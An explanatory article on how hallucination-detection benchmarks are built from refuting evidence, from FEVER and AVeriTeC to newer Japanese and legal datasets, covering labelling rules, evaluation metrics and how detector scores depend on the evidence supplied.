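# Testing hallucination detectors with refuting evidence: how the benchmarks are built and what their scores show

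## Claims, evidence and the meanings of hallucination

In research on language models, a hallucination is a fluent statement from a model that is false or that lacks support in the text the model was supposed to work from. A hallucination detector is any method for finding such statements. Researchers compare detectors on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of labeled statements. Some benchmarks pair statements with evidence that contradicts them and score each detector on how many contradictions it catches.

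A single answer is enough to show the parts of such a test. Suppose a model has to summarise a news item about a company called TechCorp. According to the item, TechCorp had quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion, analysts had expected $2.3 billion, and the share price fell 8% in after-hours trading. The model's summary is that TechCorp reported revenue of $2.1 billion, that this exceeded analysts' expectations, and that the company employs 40,000 people. (The company and its figures come from an example that Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) use in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*; the 40,000 employees are an addition.)

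### Three verdicts

The summary contains three claims, which are single statements that can be true or false. The news item supports the claim about revenue. It refutes the claim about expectations, since 2.1 is less than 2.3. It contains nothing about the number of employees, so the verdict on that claim is "not enough information".

These are the labels of FEVER, a dataset of 185,445 claims that Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) checked against Wikipedia. Annotators had to decide whether the selected sentences alone gave them strong reason to believe the claim, or "stronger reason" to believe it false. Refuting evidence therefore has to be incompatible with the claim, and a text that merely leaves the claim out does not refute it. For example, if the claim is that Shakira is Canadian and the evidence describes her as a Colombian singer, the guidelines call for "not enough information",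 because people can hold two citizenships. A sentence reporting that Canada had denied her citizenship would have been explicit enough to refute the claim.

That line is hard to maintain. Thorne and colleagues also offer "Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian Island" as evidence against the claim that Kauai is Fiji's largest island, which refutes the claim only if the reader already knows that Hawaii is not part of Fiji. Annotators always rely on some background knowledge, and they have to decide how much to allow.

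A verdict also applies to a claim paired with particular evidence, never to the claim alone. If the annotator is given TechCorp's annual report, which lists a headcount of 31,000, the verdict on the claim about employees changes from "not enough information" to "refuted", although nothing about the company has changed.

### Unfaithful to the source, or false about the world

The word "hallucination" has two main senses, and the older one concerns how a text relates to its source. Liu and colleagues trace it to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence. Summarisation researchers then adopted a similar sense. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had people read one-sentence summaries of BBC articles and mark every span that the article did not support. In one example, a summary dates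 a London mayoral election to 2016. The year is correct, but it counts as a hallucination under their definition because the article never mentions it.

Maynez and colleagues separate intrinsic hallucinations, which distort material from the source, from extrinsic ones, which add material from elsewhere that may happen to be true. They found that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous.

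In the newer sense, a hallucination is a false claim about the world. When people began asking models questions without supplying a document, there was often no source to be unfaithful to. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, call hallucinations "plausible falsehoods". For example, they asked a model for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave a different wrong date each time.

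In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) name the two criteria and give formulas for them. A claim fails *reference faithfulness* if the given reference does not support it, and fails *factual correctness* only if it is contradicted or untrue.

A claim can easily be true without being faithful to its source, or faithful without being true. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that places the most recent Summer Olympics in Cape Town. If a model is asked where the 2024 games took place according to the document and answers "Paris", its answer is true but unfaithful, while "Cape Town" would be faithful but false. In a subtler example from Liu and colleagues, a passage says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, but the model, asked where he lives, replies that he is fictional and has no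 real address. A summarisation researcher would probably mark this as a hallucination, while someone who works on open-ended question answering would probably accept it.

Bang and colleagues separate hallucination from factual error. They define a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's input or its training data. By this definition, a model whose training ended in September 2023 is out of date, not hallucinating, if it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics host. The definition is coherent, but applying it requires knowing what the training data contained. Bang and colleagues build their test questions from Wikipedia, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it.

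The definitions differ most on the claim that TechCorp has 40,000 employees. Liu and colleagues would mark it "unknown" and would not automatically call it a hallucination. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025) observe in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* that the field has no settled operational definition, and their own covers any unqualified statement that an expert judges incoherent, incorrect or *unverified*. *TRUE* (2022), in which Or Honovich and colleagues converted 11 datasets to a common format, has only two labels, "consistent" and "inconsistent". Claims that FEVER's annotators had marked "refuted" and claims they had marked "not enough information" both became "inconsistent", so a score on such a merged dataset does not measure the detection of contradictions alone.

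### Testing models and testing detectors

Many well-known hallucination benchmarks measure how often *models* hallucinate. AA-Omniscience, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, is one of these. As Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe it in *AA-Omniscience*, a model gets 6,000 difficult factual questions with no tools and an instruction to abstain when unsure, and a second model then grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of all answers that were not correct:

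$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{partially correct} + \text{incorrect} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The hallucination rate excludes correct answers, which makes it easy to misread. In the 2025 results, GPT-5 at its high setting answered 39% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it was wrong on 81% of the remaining 61%, or about half of all questions. Rates have fallen a long way since then. On the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%.

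A detector benchmark takes the statements as given and tests how well a method sorts them. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 detectors over answers to questions and tasks from 17 datasets. Real models generated the answers, but the benchmark evaluates only the detectors, by whether they give hallucinated answers higher risk scores than correct ones. Benchmarks built on refuting evidence also evaluate detectors, but the detector usually receives a claim and a piece of evidence and has to return a verdict.

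Measuring a hallucination rate is connected to detecting hallucinations, because both require deciding which answers are wrong. In AA-Omniscience, the grading model does this using a reference answer. Without the reference answer, grading would be much harder and closer to what detectors do in ordinary use.

### How to read the scores

Many detectors are based on natural language inference (NLI), the task of classifying whether one text entails a second, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. If the first text is the evidence and the second is the claim, entailment, contradiction and neutrality correspond to "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". Thorne and colleagues point out that the main difference between NLI and fact-checking is that an NLI system is given its passage, whereas a fact-checking system has to find one.

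The usual measures are easy to calculate by hand, for example when 20 of 100 claims are false and a detector flags 25 claims, 15 of them false.

*Precision* is the share of flagged claims that are false, here 15/25 or 60%. *Recall* is the share of false claims that the detector flags, here 15/20 or 75%. *HalluScan* (2026), another benchmark of detectors, also reports F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.67.

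Most detectors produce a score, so their precision and recall depend on the threshold chosen for flagging a claim. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen false claim scores higher than a randomly chosen true one. The 100 claims form 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs, and if the false claim scores higher in 1,360 of them, AUROC is 0.85. Random scores would give about 0.5. AUROC is the main measure in both *OpenHalDet* and *TRUE*.

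*Cohen's kappa* measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. The detector above agrees with the true labels on 85 claims out of 100 (15 correct flags and 70 true claims left alone). The agreement expected by chance is 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.65, so kappa is 0.20/0.35, or about 0.57, well below the raw agreement of 0.85. Kappa also measures agreement between human annotators. In the study by Valjakka and colleagues, two annotators gave the same label to 271 of 300 answers, and their kappa was 0.808.

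Benchmarks tend to contain a far larger share of false claims than ordinary use does, so precision measured on a benchmark can be misleading. FEVER's test set has equal numbers of supported, refuted and undecided claims. The detector from the example has 75% recall and raises false alarms on 10 of every 80 true claims. If it kept those rates on text in which only 2% of claims are false, its AUROC need not change, but its precision would fall from 60% to about 11%, so roughly eight in nine flags would be false alarms.

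### Sound labels, coverage and validity

All of these measures take the labels for granted. A labelling rule is *sound* if every claim it marks false is false, and its *coverage* is the share of all false claims that it marks false. (In effect these are precision and recall again, applied to the labels instead of the detector, with soundness meaning a precision of 100%.)

A sound rule, meaning one that never marks a true claim as false, can still miss most errors. Suppose a model has produced 1,000 claims, 200 of them false, and the rule marks a claim false only when some reliable text contradicts it. If such texts exist for 50 of the false claims, the rule catches those 50, a coverage of 25%. A detector could score perfectly on those 50 claims and still be useless on the other 150.

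One reason to expect gaps like this is that models invent things, and people rarely write texts to deny the existence of something nobody had thought of. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of model output in which the construction of the Eiffel Tower led to the extinction of the "Parisian tiger". A patient annotator might be able to refute that with a book on where tigers have lived. Bang and colleagues describe output that praises the collections of Storyhouse, a bookshop in Hong Kong that does not exist. It is hard to think of a text that would refute this, other than a complete register of the city's shops.

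Soundness requires that the evidence be true and that whoever applied the label understood the evidence. The Cape Town document is false, and it refutes the true claim that the 2024 Olympics took place in Paris.

The *validity* of a score is how well it predicts a detector's performance on the errors the detector is meant to catch in use. Psychologists have long asked about the validity of their tests. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. Only 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting.

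Even a benchmark with good labels can mislead, because false claims that people write for a test may differ from the ones models produce unprompted, and a detector can pick up on the difference. *PARALLAX* (2026) checks for shortcuts of this general kind by comparing every AUROC above 0.85 with that of a baseline that uses only surface features of the text. It treats a gap of less than 0.05 as a warning that the detector may add nothing beyond the baseline.

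### Four views

Researchers disagree about what a benchmark should label as a hallucination and what a detector should use to find one. Valjakka and colleagues argue that when the goal is factual correctness, only contradicted or untrue claims should count, because a true detail missing from a short reference is not an error. Some results in learning theory also support using labelled falsehoods. According to these results, a learner that sees false statements marked as false can succeed in cases where one that sees only true statements cannot.

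Others, including Norman and colleagues, want unsupported claims to count as well, because an invented bookshop can mislead a reader even if no published source denies that it exists. Many detectors use no outside evidence. The methods in *OpenHalDet* look instead for disagreement among several answers to the same question, low probabilities on the words a model chose, or patterns in the model's internal activations.

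## How benchmarks are built from refuting evidence

A benchmark of this kind needs false claims and texts that contradict them, and researchers can start from either. In *evidence-first construction*, they alter a true text to produce a claim that the original contradicts. In *claim-first construction*, they take a claim that somebody has already made and search for texts that settle whether it is true. Evidence-first construction takes little effort and easily produces contradictions. Claim-first construction is slow, and the search often finds no text that settles the claim, but the errors it collects are ones that a person or a model really made.

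A small example will do for both. The Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937, and the false claim is that it opened in 1933.

### Altering a true sentence

FEVER, the dataset of Wikipedia claims, is the standard case of evidence-first construction. Thorne and colleagues sampled sentences from the introductions of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages. An annotator received a sentence, wrote simple claims based on it, and then altered each claim in up to six ways. Starting from "The Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937", the results might look like this:

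| Alteration | New claim | Verdict from the source sentence alone |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase | The Golden Gate Bridge's opening was in 1937 | Supported |
| Negate | The Golden Gate Bridge has never opened | Refuted |
| Substitute something similar | The Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1933 | Refuted |
| Substitute something dissimilar | The Golden Gate Bridge won an engineering prize | Not enough information |
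| Make more specific | The Golden Gate Bridge opened in May 1937 | Not enough information |
| Make more general | The Golden Gate Bridge opened in the 1930s | Supported |

How a claim was altered doesn't determine its label. In an example from the FEVER guidelines, "Barack Obama toured the UK" becomes "Barack Obama visited France", which the original does not contradict, since he could have done both. Thorne and colleagues therefore made labelling a separate task. The labellers knew which page a claim came from but not which sentence. They searched that page and the pages linked from it, could add any other Wikipedia page, and recorded the sentences that supported or refuted the claim.

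The claim about 1933 counts as refuted because a bridge opens only once. Under the guidelines, a sentence that gives a different answer can refute a claim if only one answer is possible. For example, a sentence dating the finale of *Friends* to 2004 refutes the claim that David Schwimmer finished acting in it in 2005. The rule doesn't apply when several answers can be true together, as with citizenships in the Shakira example.

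Five annotators labelled each of 7,506 FEVER claims, with a Fleiss' kappa (a measure of agreement among more than two annotators) of 0.68. Thorne and colleagues also checked 227 examples and judged 91.2% of them correct. Most of the rest had the right label but insufficient evidence. Other researchers have since corrected some of FEVER's labels.

Finding the evidence was harder than judging it. Expert annotators with no time limit collected every relevant sentence they could find. The ordinary annotators, who were advised to spend two to three minutes per claim, had found 72% of those sentences. Much of what they missed was redundant; one expert, for example, added 34 sentences showing that Akshay Kumar is an actor. But an annotator who misses the only contradicting sentence will label a false claim "not enough information".

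Annotators also had trouble writing good negations. Most just added "not", so Thorne and colleagues highlighted the word in the interface to discourage its use. Some of the answers could still be guessed from the wording of FEVER's claims alone.

Every dataset with this design also lacks evidence for claims that no text settles, so anyone who wants to train a detector on claim–evidence pairs has to supply some. Thorne and colleagues tried sentences drawn at random from Wikipedia, and also sentences from the page most similar to the claim. When given the right evidence, their better model classified 88% of claims correctly if it had been trained with random sentences and 81% if it had been trained with sentences from similar pages. When the model had to find its own evidence, the figures were 24% and 33%. For a claim about the Golden Gate Bridge, a sentence about the bridge's construction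 would teach a model more than a random sentence about a cricket club, which is too obviously irrelevant.

### Reusing fact-checking data for language models

In 2023 and 2024, several groups turned FEVER and similar datasets into tests for hallucination. The models they used are well out of date, but other groups still use their methods.

Cao, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *AutoHall*, started from claims with known verdicts. They gave a model each claim without its verdict and asked for a reference, which was a source relevant to the claim with a one-paragraph summary. The model then used the reference to judge whether the claim was true. If its answer disagreed with the known verdict, they labelled the reference a hallucination. For example, one true claim was that the sun had shown a slight cooling trend during the last 35 years of global warming. ChatGPT offered a NASA article according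 to which the sun's energy had been increasing. This contradicted the claim, so the reference went into the dataset as a hallucination. To balance the classes, they added an equal number of references that had led the model to the known verdict.

In AutoHall, the model makes its own errors, though in response to a rather unusual request. Nobody alters a source text, so the method is not quite evidence-first. Cao and colleagues checked 100 of the classifications by hand and found 92% correct. Most of the mistakes were hallucinations that the method had missed. It can also miss an invented study if the reference citing it points to the right verdict.

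WiCE, one of the three source datasets, records whether the articles cited on a Wikipedia page support a given claim. Cao and colleagues treat "not supported" as false, so a model that correctly accepts a true but unsupported claim counts as hallucinating. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had hallucination rates of 1% to 3% on the other two datasets and 31% to 34% on WiCE. Cao and colleagues suggest that the model may have been trained on the other two, and the labels could also explain part of the gap.

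Chen, Song and colleagues (2023) built *FactCHD* by giving ChatGPT facts and telling it whether to write a factual or a non-factual answer. The facts for simple questions came from FEVER and related datasets, and those for harder questions came from knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between entities. The researchers followed several links to make *multi-hop* questions, which require combining facts. They also made comparison questions, such as whether the Alps or the Pyrenees are higher, and questions about sets. ChatGPT then wrote a chain of evidence to justify each label. Groups of three annotators vetted the results, leaving 6,960 test examples, and their agreement on a sample of 100 was 0.808 (kappa).

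Following links mechanically can produce strange questions. In one example that Chen and colleagues showed ChatGPT, the question is about how many children a country's leader had. The country is identified as the one where the distributor of the film *The Killer Inside Me* operates. The evidence links the film to Warner Bros., Warner Bros. to the United States, and the United States to John F. Kennedy, who had four children, so the answer "two" is non-factual. But the United States has had dozens of leaders, and the question doesn't specify Kennedy.

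FEVER's claims usually come with very little evidence, whereas a search engine returns many pages of mixed relevance. *HALU-J* (Wang, Chern and colleagues, 2024) introduces ME-FEVER, a dataset that imitates search results by adding passages to each of 3,901 FEVER claims: two on unrelated subjects, four on the right subject that have no bearing on the claim, and up to three designed to mislead. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the misleading passages, which had to suggest the wrong verdict without settling the claim. For the false claim about the Golden Gate Bridge, such a passage could describe the celebrations at the start of construction in 1933.

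The extra misleading passages made the task harder. GPT-4o's accuracy was 88% on ordinary FEVER claims and 83% on ME-FEVER, while that of Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, a small open model, dropped from 79% to 49%. GPT-4-Turbo also filtered out passages that changed the verdict, so a limitation of the labels is that they depend on how one model distinguishes misleading passages from refuting ones.

Many benchmarks still start with the evidence and derive claims from it. According to *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), most hallucination benchmarks use language models to generate their incorrect responses. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) uses court decisions as its source texts. Its 3,396 claims are supported, refuted or "not found" in the ratio 1:2:1. Some of the "not found" claims contain a plausible detail that the decision doesn't mention, such as the length of a criminal sentence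 or the name of the trial judge. For *ClaimDB* (2026), GPT-5 generated claims from correct question–answer pairs about databases. The benchmark has 64,000 examples, too many for people to check, so a panel of models did the checking and removed about 14%.

### Starting from a claim

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) lists seven criteria for benchmarks. The first is that hallucinations should be "organic", meaning that they come from a model's natural responses, so deliberately created errors don't meet it. Claim-first construction can provide organic hallucinations, but benchmark builders then have to find the evidence that refutes them.

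The best-known claim-first dataset, *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023), uses claims made by people. It began with 8,000 articles by professional fact-checkers and finished with 4,568 claims that 50 organisations had checked. The steps are much the same for claims from a model. Suppose a model asked about San Francisco's landmarks writes of the Golden Gate Bridge, "It opened in 1933 and is painted orange."

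The builders first extract the claims and rewrite each so that it makes sense alone. Here the sentence yields two claims, and "it" becomes "the Golden Gate Bridge". One claim in AVeriTeC originally read "we have 21 million unemployed", which nobody can check without knowing who "we" are. *DeepFact* (2026), which tests the checking of long research reports, instead uses whole sentences copied from a report as claims. If any part of a sentence is contradicted or inconclusive, the entire sentence gets that label.

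The next step is to write the search queries. "Golden Gate Bridge opening date" is a better query than the claim itself, which is likely to bring up pages that mention 1933. AVeriTeC's annotators broke each claim down into an average of 2.6 questions and answered them from the web. Schlichtkrull and colleagues examined 20 claims to see how much the questions matter. Searching with the claim and machine-written questions found useful evidence for 9 of them, and they put the figure at 16 for a search with the annotators' questions.

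Retrieval also needs restrictions. A fact-checking article about the claim would reveal the verdict, and a page written later might contain information that was not available when the claim was made. Schlichtkrull and colleagues therefore excluded the original fact-checking article and limited the search to documents published before the claim. About 6% of the answers in the development set still came from fact-checking sites.

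Then someone has to decide how each page relates to the claim. A page stating that the bridge opened to traffic in May 1937 refutes the claim that it opened in 1933. Suppose the only relevant sentence on another page is "Construction of the Golden Gate Bridge began in 1933". It has the same bridge and year as the claim, so a detector that mostly matches words may take it for support. But 1933 is when construction began, and the sentence gives no date for the opening.

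The page doesn't refute the claim either. Its sentence would be true whether the bridge opened that December or in 1937. Most readers will correctly suspect that such a large bridge takes more than a year to build, but they know this from elsewhere. Under FEVER's guidelines, annotators should not use such knowledge to reach a verdict. AVeriTeC allows more use of common sense. For example, if 33% of a group had been vaccinated by January 31, an annotator may conclude that 50% by February 1 is unlikely. By that standard, a page dating the start of construction to late December 1933 might be enough to refute the claim.

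The construction page also shows how the two approaches can lead to different tests. An annotator altering "1937" could just as well write 1947, and probably no page would seem to support that date. A model is more likely to write 1933 because texts about the bridge often mention that year, and a search will then return those same texts.

Language models can classify the evidence, but they have trouble with the "refuted" label. *LLMpedia* (2026), a study of encyclopedia articles written by models, had a human expert review a model judge's verdicts. With Wikipedia as evidence, the expert agreed with 87.9% of "supported" verdicts and 81.8% of "refuted" ones. With evidence from the web, the figures were 93.3% and 70%, though the sample had only ten verdicts of each kind. Most of the disagreements about "refuted" concerned whether the evidence contradicted the claim or merely failed to mention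 it. As a crude but sensible remedy, the program changes a "refuted" verdict to "insufficient" if the judge's explanation contains a phrase like "does not mention". This affected 2.3% of the "refuted" verdicts.

Human checking is hard to avoid, especially for negative labels. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), annotators reviewed labels from VeriScore, an automatic method for scoring factuality, and confirmed 97% of the "supported" labels but only 65% of the "unsupported" ones.

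People did all the labelling for AVeriTeC. To check a verdict, a new annotator gave their own after seeing only the questions and answers, not the fact-checking article. If the two verdicts differed, other annotators repeated the work, and if the verdicts still disagreed, Schlichtkrull and colleagues discarded the claim. About a quarter of the claims in the final dataset had gone through the process twice. When a second team redid 100 claims, agreement measured by kappa was 0.619 using a version meant for unbalanced labels and 0.503 using Fleiss' version.

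Finally, the builders may want to balance the classes. About 60% of AVeriTeC's claims are refuted, since journalists tend to pick claims that look false. The rest are supported, lack enough evidence, or carry a fourth label for conflicting evidence and cherry-picking. Because of this skew, a detector that always answered "refuted" would score 66% on the AVeriTeC sample used in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026). *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) uses a more balanced sample, with 105 refuted claims, 105 supported claims and 45 with each of the other two labels, so giving the same answer every time would score at most 35%. However, accuracy on the balanced sample no longer estimates accuracy on the full dataset.

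### Claims from model answers

Fact-checkers have never written about most of what language models produce, so a benchmark of model claims usually can't start from existing fact-checking articles. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) built JSFactCheckBench, a Japanese benchmark of 1,913 claims, from scratch.

Niwa and colleagues took 85 questions based on misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media, for example whether it is free to call an ambulance in Japan. They put each question to two models from a pool of eleven, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A small model, Llama 3 8B, split the 170 answers into claims and wrote a search query for each claim. The researchers kept only results from a list of 1,397 web domains, mainly those of government bodies, universities, companies and news organisations, and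 left out two fact-checking sites. This gave an average of 9.4 pages per claim.

Three annotators then independently judged every claim and recorded the page and passage they relied on. For example, one answer included the claim that calling an ambulance normally incurs a fee. The annotators labelled it refuted because they found a passage stating that users currently pay nothing. Each label applies as of a stated date because charges and laws change. The annotators also marked whether each claim directly answers the question or only adds detail. The annotation took 294 hours and cost about $7.50 per claim.

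Here is how the labels came out:

| Label | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 929 | 48.6% |
| Refuted | 250 | 13.1% |
| Not enough information | 559 | 29.2% |
| Impossible to evaluate (opinions, hypotheticals and the like) | 175 | 9.1% |

The evidence refuted 21% of the claims it settled. It left more than twice as many claims unsettled as it refuted, even though the searches found pages for all but two claims. For an unsettled claim, the annotators usually had about nine pages to look at, none of which settled it. Niwa and colleagues kept these proportions instead of balancing the classes.

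Some of the labelling rules are open to question. If one annotator chose "refuted" and the other two chose "not enough information", the final label was "refuted", because that one annotator had produced evidence. This makes sense if the other two missed a passage, but less so if they had read it and thought that it didn't contradict the claim, which is the point on which the human expert and the model judge in *LLMpedia* most often disagreed. There is also an exception for claims that something has not happened, such as that Japan's weather agency has *not* announced extreme heat from April 2024. If the pages contained no sign of such an announcement, the annotators treated its absence as evidence and marked the claim as supported.

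As a check, two more annotators relabelled 50 claims, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94% of them. The new annotators worked from the passages the original annotators had chosen, so the check tested how claims were labelled but not how the passages were found.

### What the detector receives

A benchmark's builders also decide what to give the detector, and this determines what the test measures. For example, the claim might be that the Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1933. If the detector receives only the claim, it must already have stored the correct year, 1937. If it also receives a sentence giving the 1937 opening, it only has to compare the two years. If it has a search tool, it has to find that sentence and not rely on the page about the bridge's construction.

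*Mycelium* (2026), a survey of hallucination detection, treats a score as describing a detector and a benchmark together, including the evidence the benchmark makes available. In *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), a detector with access to evidence reached an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.99 and beat the paper's own method, which uses none. With similar caution, the paper does not treat the two as direct competitors. It recommends checking against evidence wherever reliable evidence exists.

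Access to evidence can make a large difference. Schlichtkrull and colleagues tested their baseline system on AVeriTeC, and its macro-F1 was 0.17 without evidence, 0.23 with evidence it had retrieved and 0.49 with the annotators' evidence. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for each label, so rare labels count as much as common ones. In *ClaimCheck* (2025), GPT-4o without evidence got 53.2% of AVeriTeC's development claims right, which is worse than answering "refuted" every time (61%). InFact, which also runs on GPT-4o but reads from a fixed store of web pages, got 72.4%.

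Evidence helps detectors more on some types of question than on others. Chen and colleagues gave the correct facts to a small model that they had trained as a detector on FactCHD. Its F1 rose from 63 to 96 on multi-hop questions, but only from 69.9 to 70.5 on comparison questions. The model had apparently lacked the facts it needed for the multi-hop questions, while on the comparison questions it seems to have had trouble using the facts.

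Niwa and colleagues made the most detailed comparison. They tested four open Japanese models, with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and two commercial ones, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, on the 1,738 claims that could be evaluated. Each model received no evidence, the deciding passage, a long extract from the page containing that passage, or short extracts from up to ten pages. These are the macro-F1 scores when the models received no other information:

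| Evidence | Llama-3.1-Swallow | Qwen3-Swallow | LLM-jp-4 | Mistral-Nemo-Ja | GPT-5.1 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.444 | 0.463 | 0.485 | 0.490 | 0.549 | 0.600 |
| Deciding passage | 0.691 | 0.695 | 0.752 | 0.724 | 0.770 | 0.753 |
| One page | 0.569 | 0.670 | 0.670 | 0.629 | 0.701 | 0.718 |
| Up to ten pages | 0.458 | 0.622 | 0.624 | 0.581 | 0.700 | 0.705 |

Random guessing would score about 0.31. When the six models are given the deciding passage, their scores are all within 0.08 of one another, so a small open model would score about as high as GPT-5.1 on a benchmark that tested only this condition. When they have ten pages to choose from, the gap between best and worst is 0.25. The commercial models score almost as high with ten pages as with one, while the open models score 0.05 to 0.11 lower. With ten pages, Llama-3.1-Swallow scores barely higher than it does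 with no evidence.

Adding the original question and the model's full answer made a bigger difference. The models were told to use this context only to work out what the claim referred to, but the open models' scores fell sharply. When LLM-jp-4 had the deciding passage, adding the context raised the share of claims it labelled as supported from 54% to 93% and lowered its macro-F1 from 0.741 to 0.370. Niwa and colleagues think the open models treated the surrounding answer as evidence for the claim. GPT-5.1's score fell from 0.776 to 0.714, and Sonnet 5's only from 0.761 to 0.750. This matters in practice because a detector checking a chatbot's answer will often be given the whole answer.

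Stating the date for which the label holds changed scores by at most 0.063, and the effect was statistically significant for three of the six models. All six were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary claims. The gap ranged from 0.036 to 0.124 and was also significant for three models. Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy (0.746, from one page of evidence), but it scored 0.670 on direct answers, compared with 0.707 for GPT-5.1. The overall score mostly reflects accuracy on supplementary claims, because there are about two and a half times as many of them as direct answers.

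Even the ten-page condition is easier than real searching, because Niwa and colleagues had already retrieved the pages, and the extract from the page that the annotators cited always included the deciding passage. The 2025 AVeriTeC competition came closer to real use. According to *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025), systems had to use open models, find their own evidence and finish each claim in under a minute, and a correct verdict counted only if the evidence matched the annotators' evidence closely enough. The winning score was 0.33 (*AIC CTU@FEVER 8*, 2025). This score is hard to compare with the others because a system could lose a point for a wrong verdict or for a correct one based on a page that the annotators hadn't used.

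## The case for counting only contradicted or untrue claims

In an example from Valjakka and colleagues, the question is which city the River Yarra flows through, and the reference answer is "Melbourne". A model replied that the river flows through Melbourne, the capital of the Australian state of Victoria. The added detail is true, but the reference doesn't mention Victoria. Anyone who marks every claim the reference doesn't support as false has to mark this answer as a hallucination.

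The argument against counting unsupported claims as hallucinations is that a claim's absence from the source doesn't show whether it is true. What a source leaves out depends on its length and its author's interests. An answer can therefore be correct and still fail because it includes details the source lacks, and the more true details it adds, the more likely it is to fail.

### What a missing statement means

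The same question comes up for people who build knowledge bases, which store facts as simple statements. Under the closed-world assumption, any statement missing from the knowledge base is treated as false. This works for an airline's passenger list, since someone who isn't on it has no seat. Under the open-world assumption, a missing statement is treated as unknown. According to *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023), most web-scale knowledge bases use the open-world assumption.

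*Machine Knowledge* (2020) gives the example of a knowledge base with 500 songs by Bob Dylan. If someone asks whether Dylan wrote the national anthem of Vanuatu, the right answer is "maybe", even though the idea is absurd. The answer becomes "no" only if the knowledge base names a different composer. FEVER's rule for claims with only one possible answer follows the same reasoning.

One intermediate assumption is that if a knowledge base lists any value for some property of a person, it lists all of them. If it listed only Polish citizenship for Marie Curie, this assumption would wrongly rule out her French citizenship.

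A claim's absence from a source can be informative when the source would probably have mentioned the claim if it were true. Suppose 80 of 100 claims are true, and a source supports 90% of the true ones and none of the false ones. That leaves 8 true claims and 20 false ones unsupported, so only 29% of the unsupported claims are true. If the source supports just 5% of the true claims, 79% of the unsupported ones are true, which is close to the original 80%. The argument for counting only contradicted or untrue claims is therefore strongest for short references like "Melbourne".

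In summarisation research, Maynez and colleagues used the term "factual hallucination" for correct information that is missing from the source document. They found no consensus on whether to tolerate it, and assumed it was acceptable if it led to better summaries that were still factual. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) turned the distinction between factual and non-factual hallucinations into a classification task. For each name or other entity in a summary, a classifier decides whether a reader could infer it from the document and, if not, whether it is factual anyway.

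### The two criteria as formulas

Valjakka and colleagues define both criteria for a whole answer $a$ and a set of reference answers $R$. A value of 1 means that the answer is a hallucination:

$$y_{\text{faith}}(a,R)=1 \iff \text{for some claim } c \text{ in } a,\ R\not\models c$$

$$y_{\text{fact}}(a,R)=1 \iff \text{for some claim } c \text{ in } a,\ R\models\neg c \text{ or } c \text{ is specific but untrue}$$

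Here $R\models c$ means that the reference gives sufficient evidence for claim $c$, and $R\models\neg c$ means that the reference contradicts $c$. A specific claim states a checkable detail, such as a date, name or number.

If the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the reference is "Paris", there are four main cases:

| Answer | Reference faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|
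| Paris | Passes | Passes |
| Lyon | Fails | Fails |
| Paris, founded in 1887 | Fails | Fails |
| Paris, which lies on the Seine | Fails | Passes |

The criteria disagree only in the last case, where a correct answer includes a true detail that the reference lacks. As long as the reference is true, it never supports a false claim. Faithfulness labels therefore flag every false claim, but they also flag true claims that the reference doesn't support.

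The third case matters for benchmarks built on refuting evidence. The reference "Paris" doesn't contradict a founding date of 1887, so a rule that counted only contradictions of the reference would pass this answer. Judging the answer by factual correctness catches the error, because someone checks the date outside the reference.

### Testing the criteria on 900 answers

Valjakka and colleagues tested how much the choice of criterion matters in practice. They drew 300 questions from TriviaQA (trivia), HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, answered every question.

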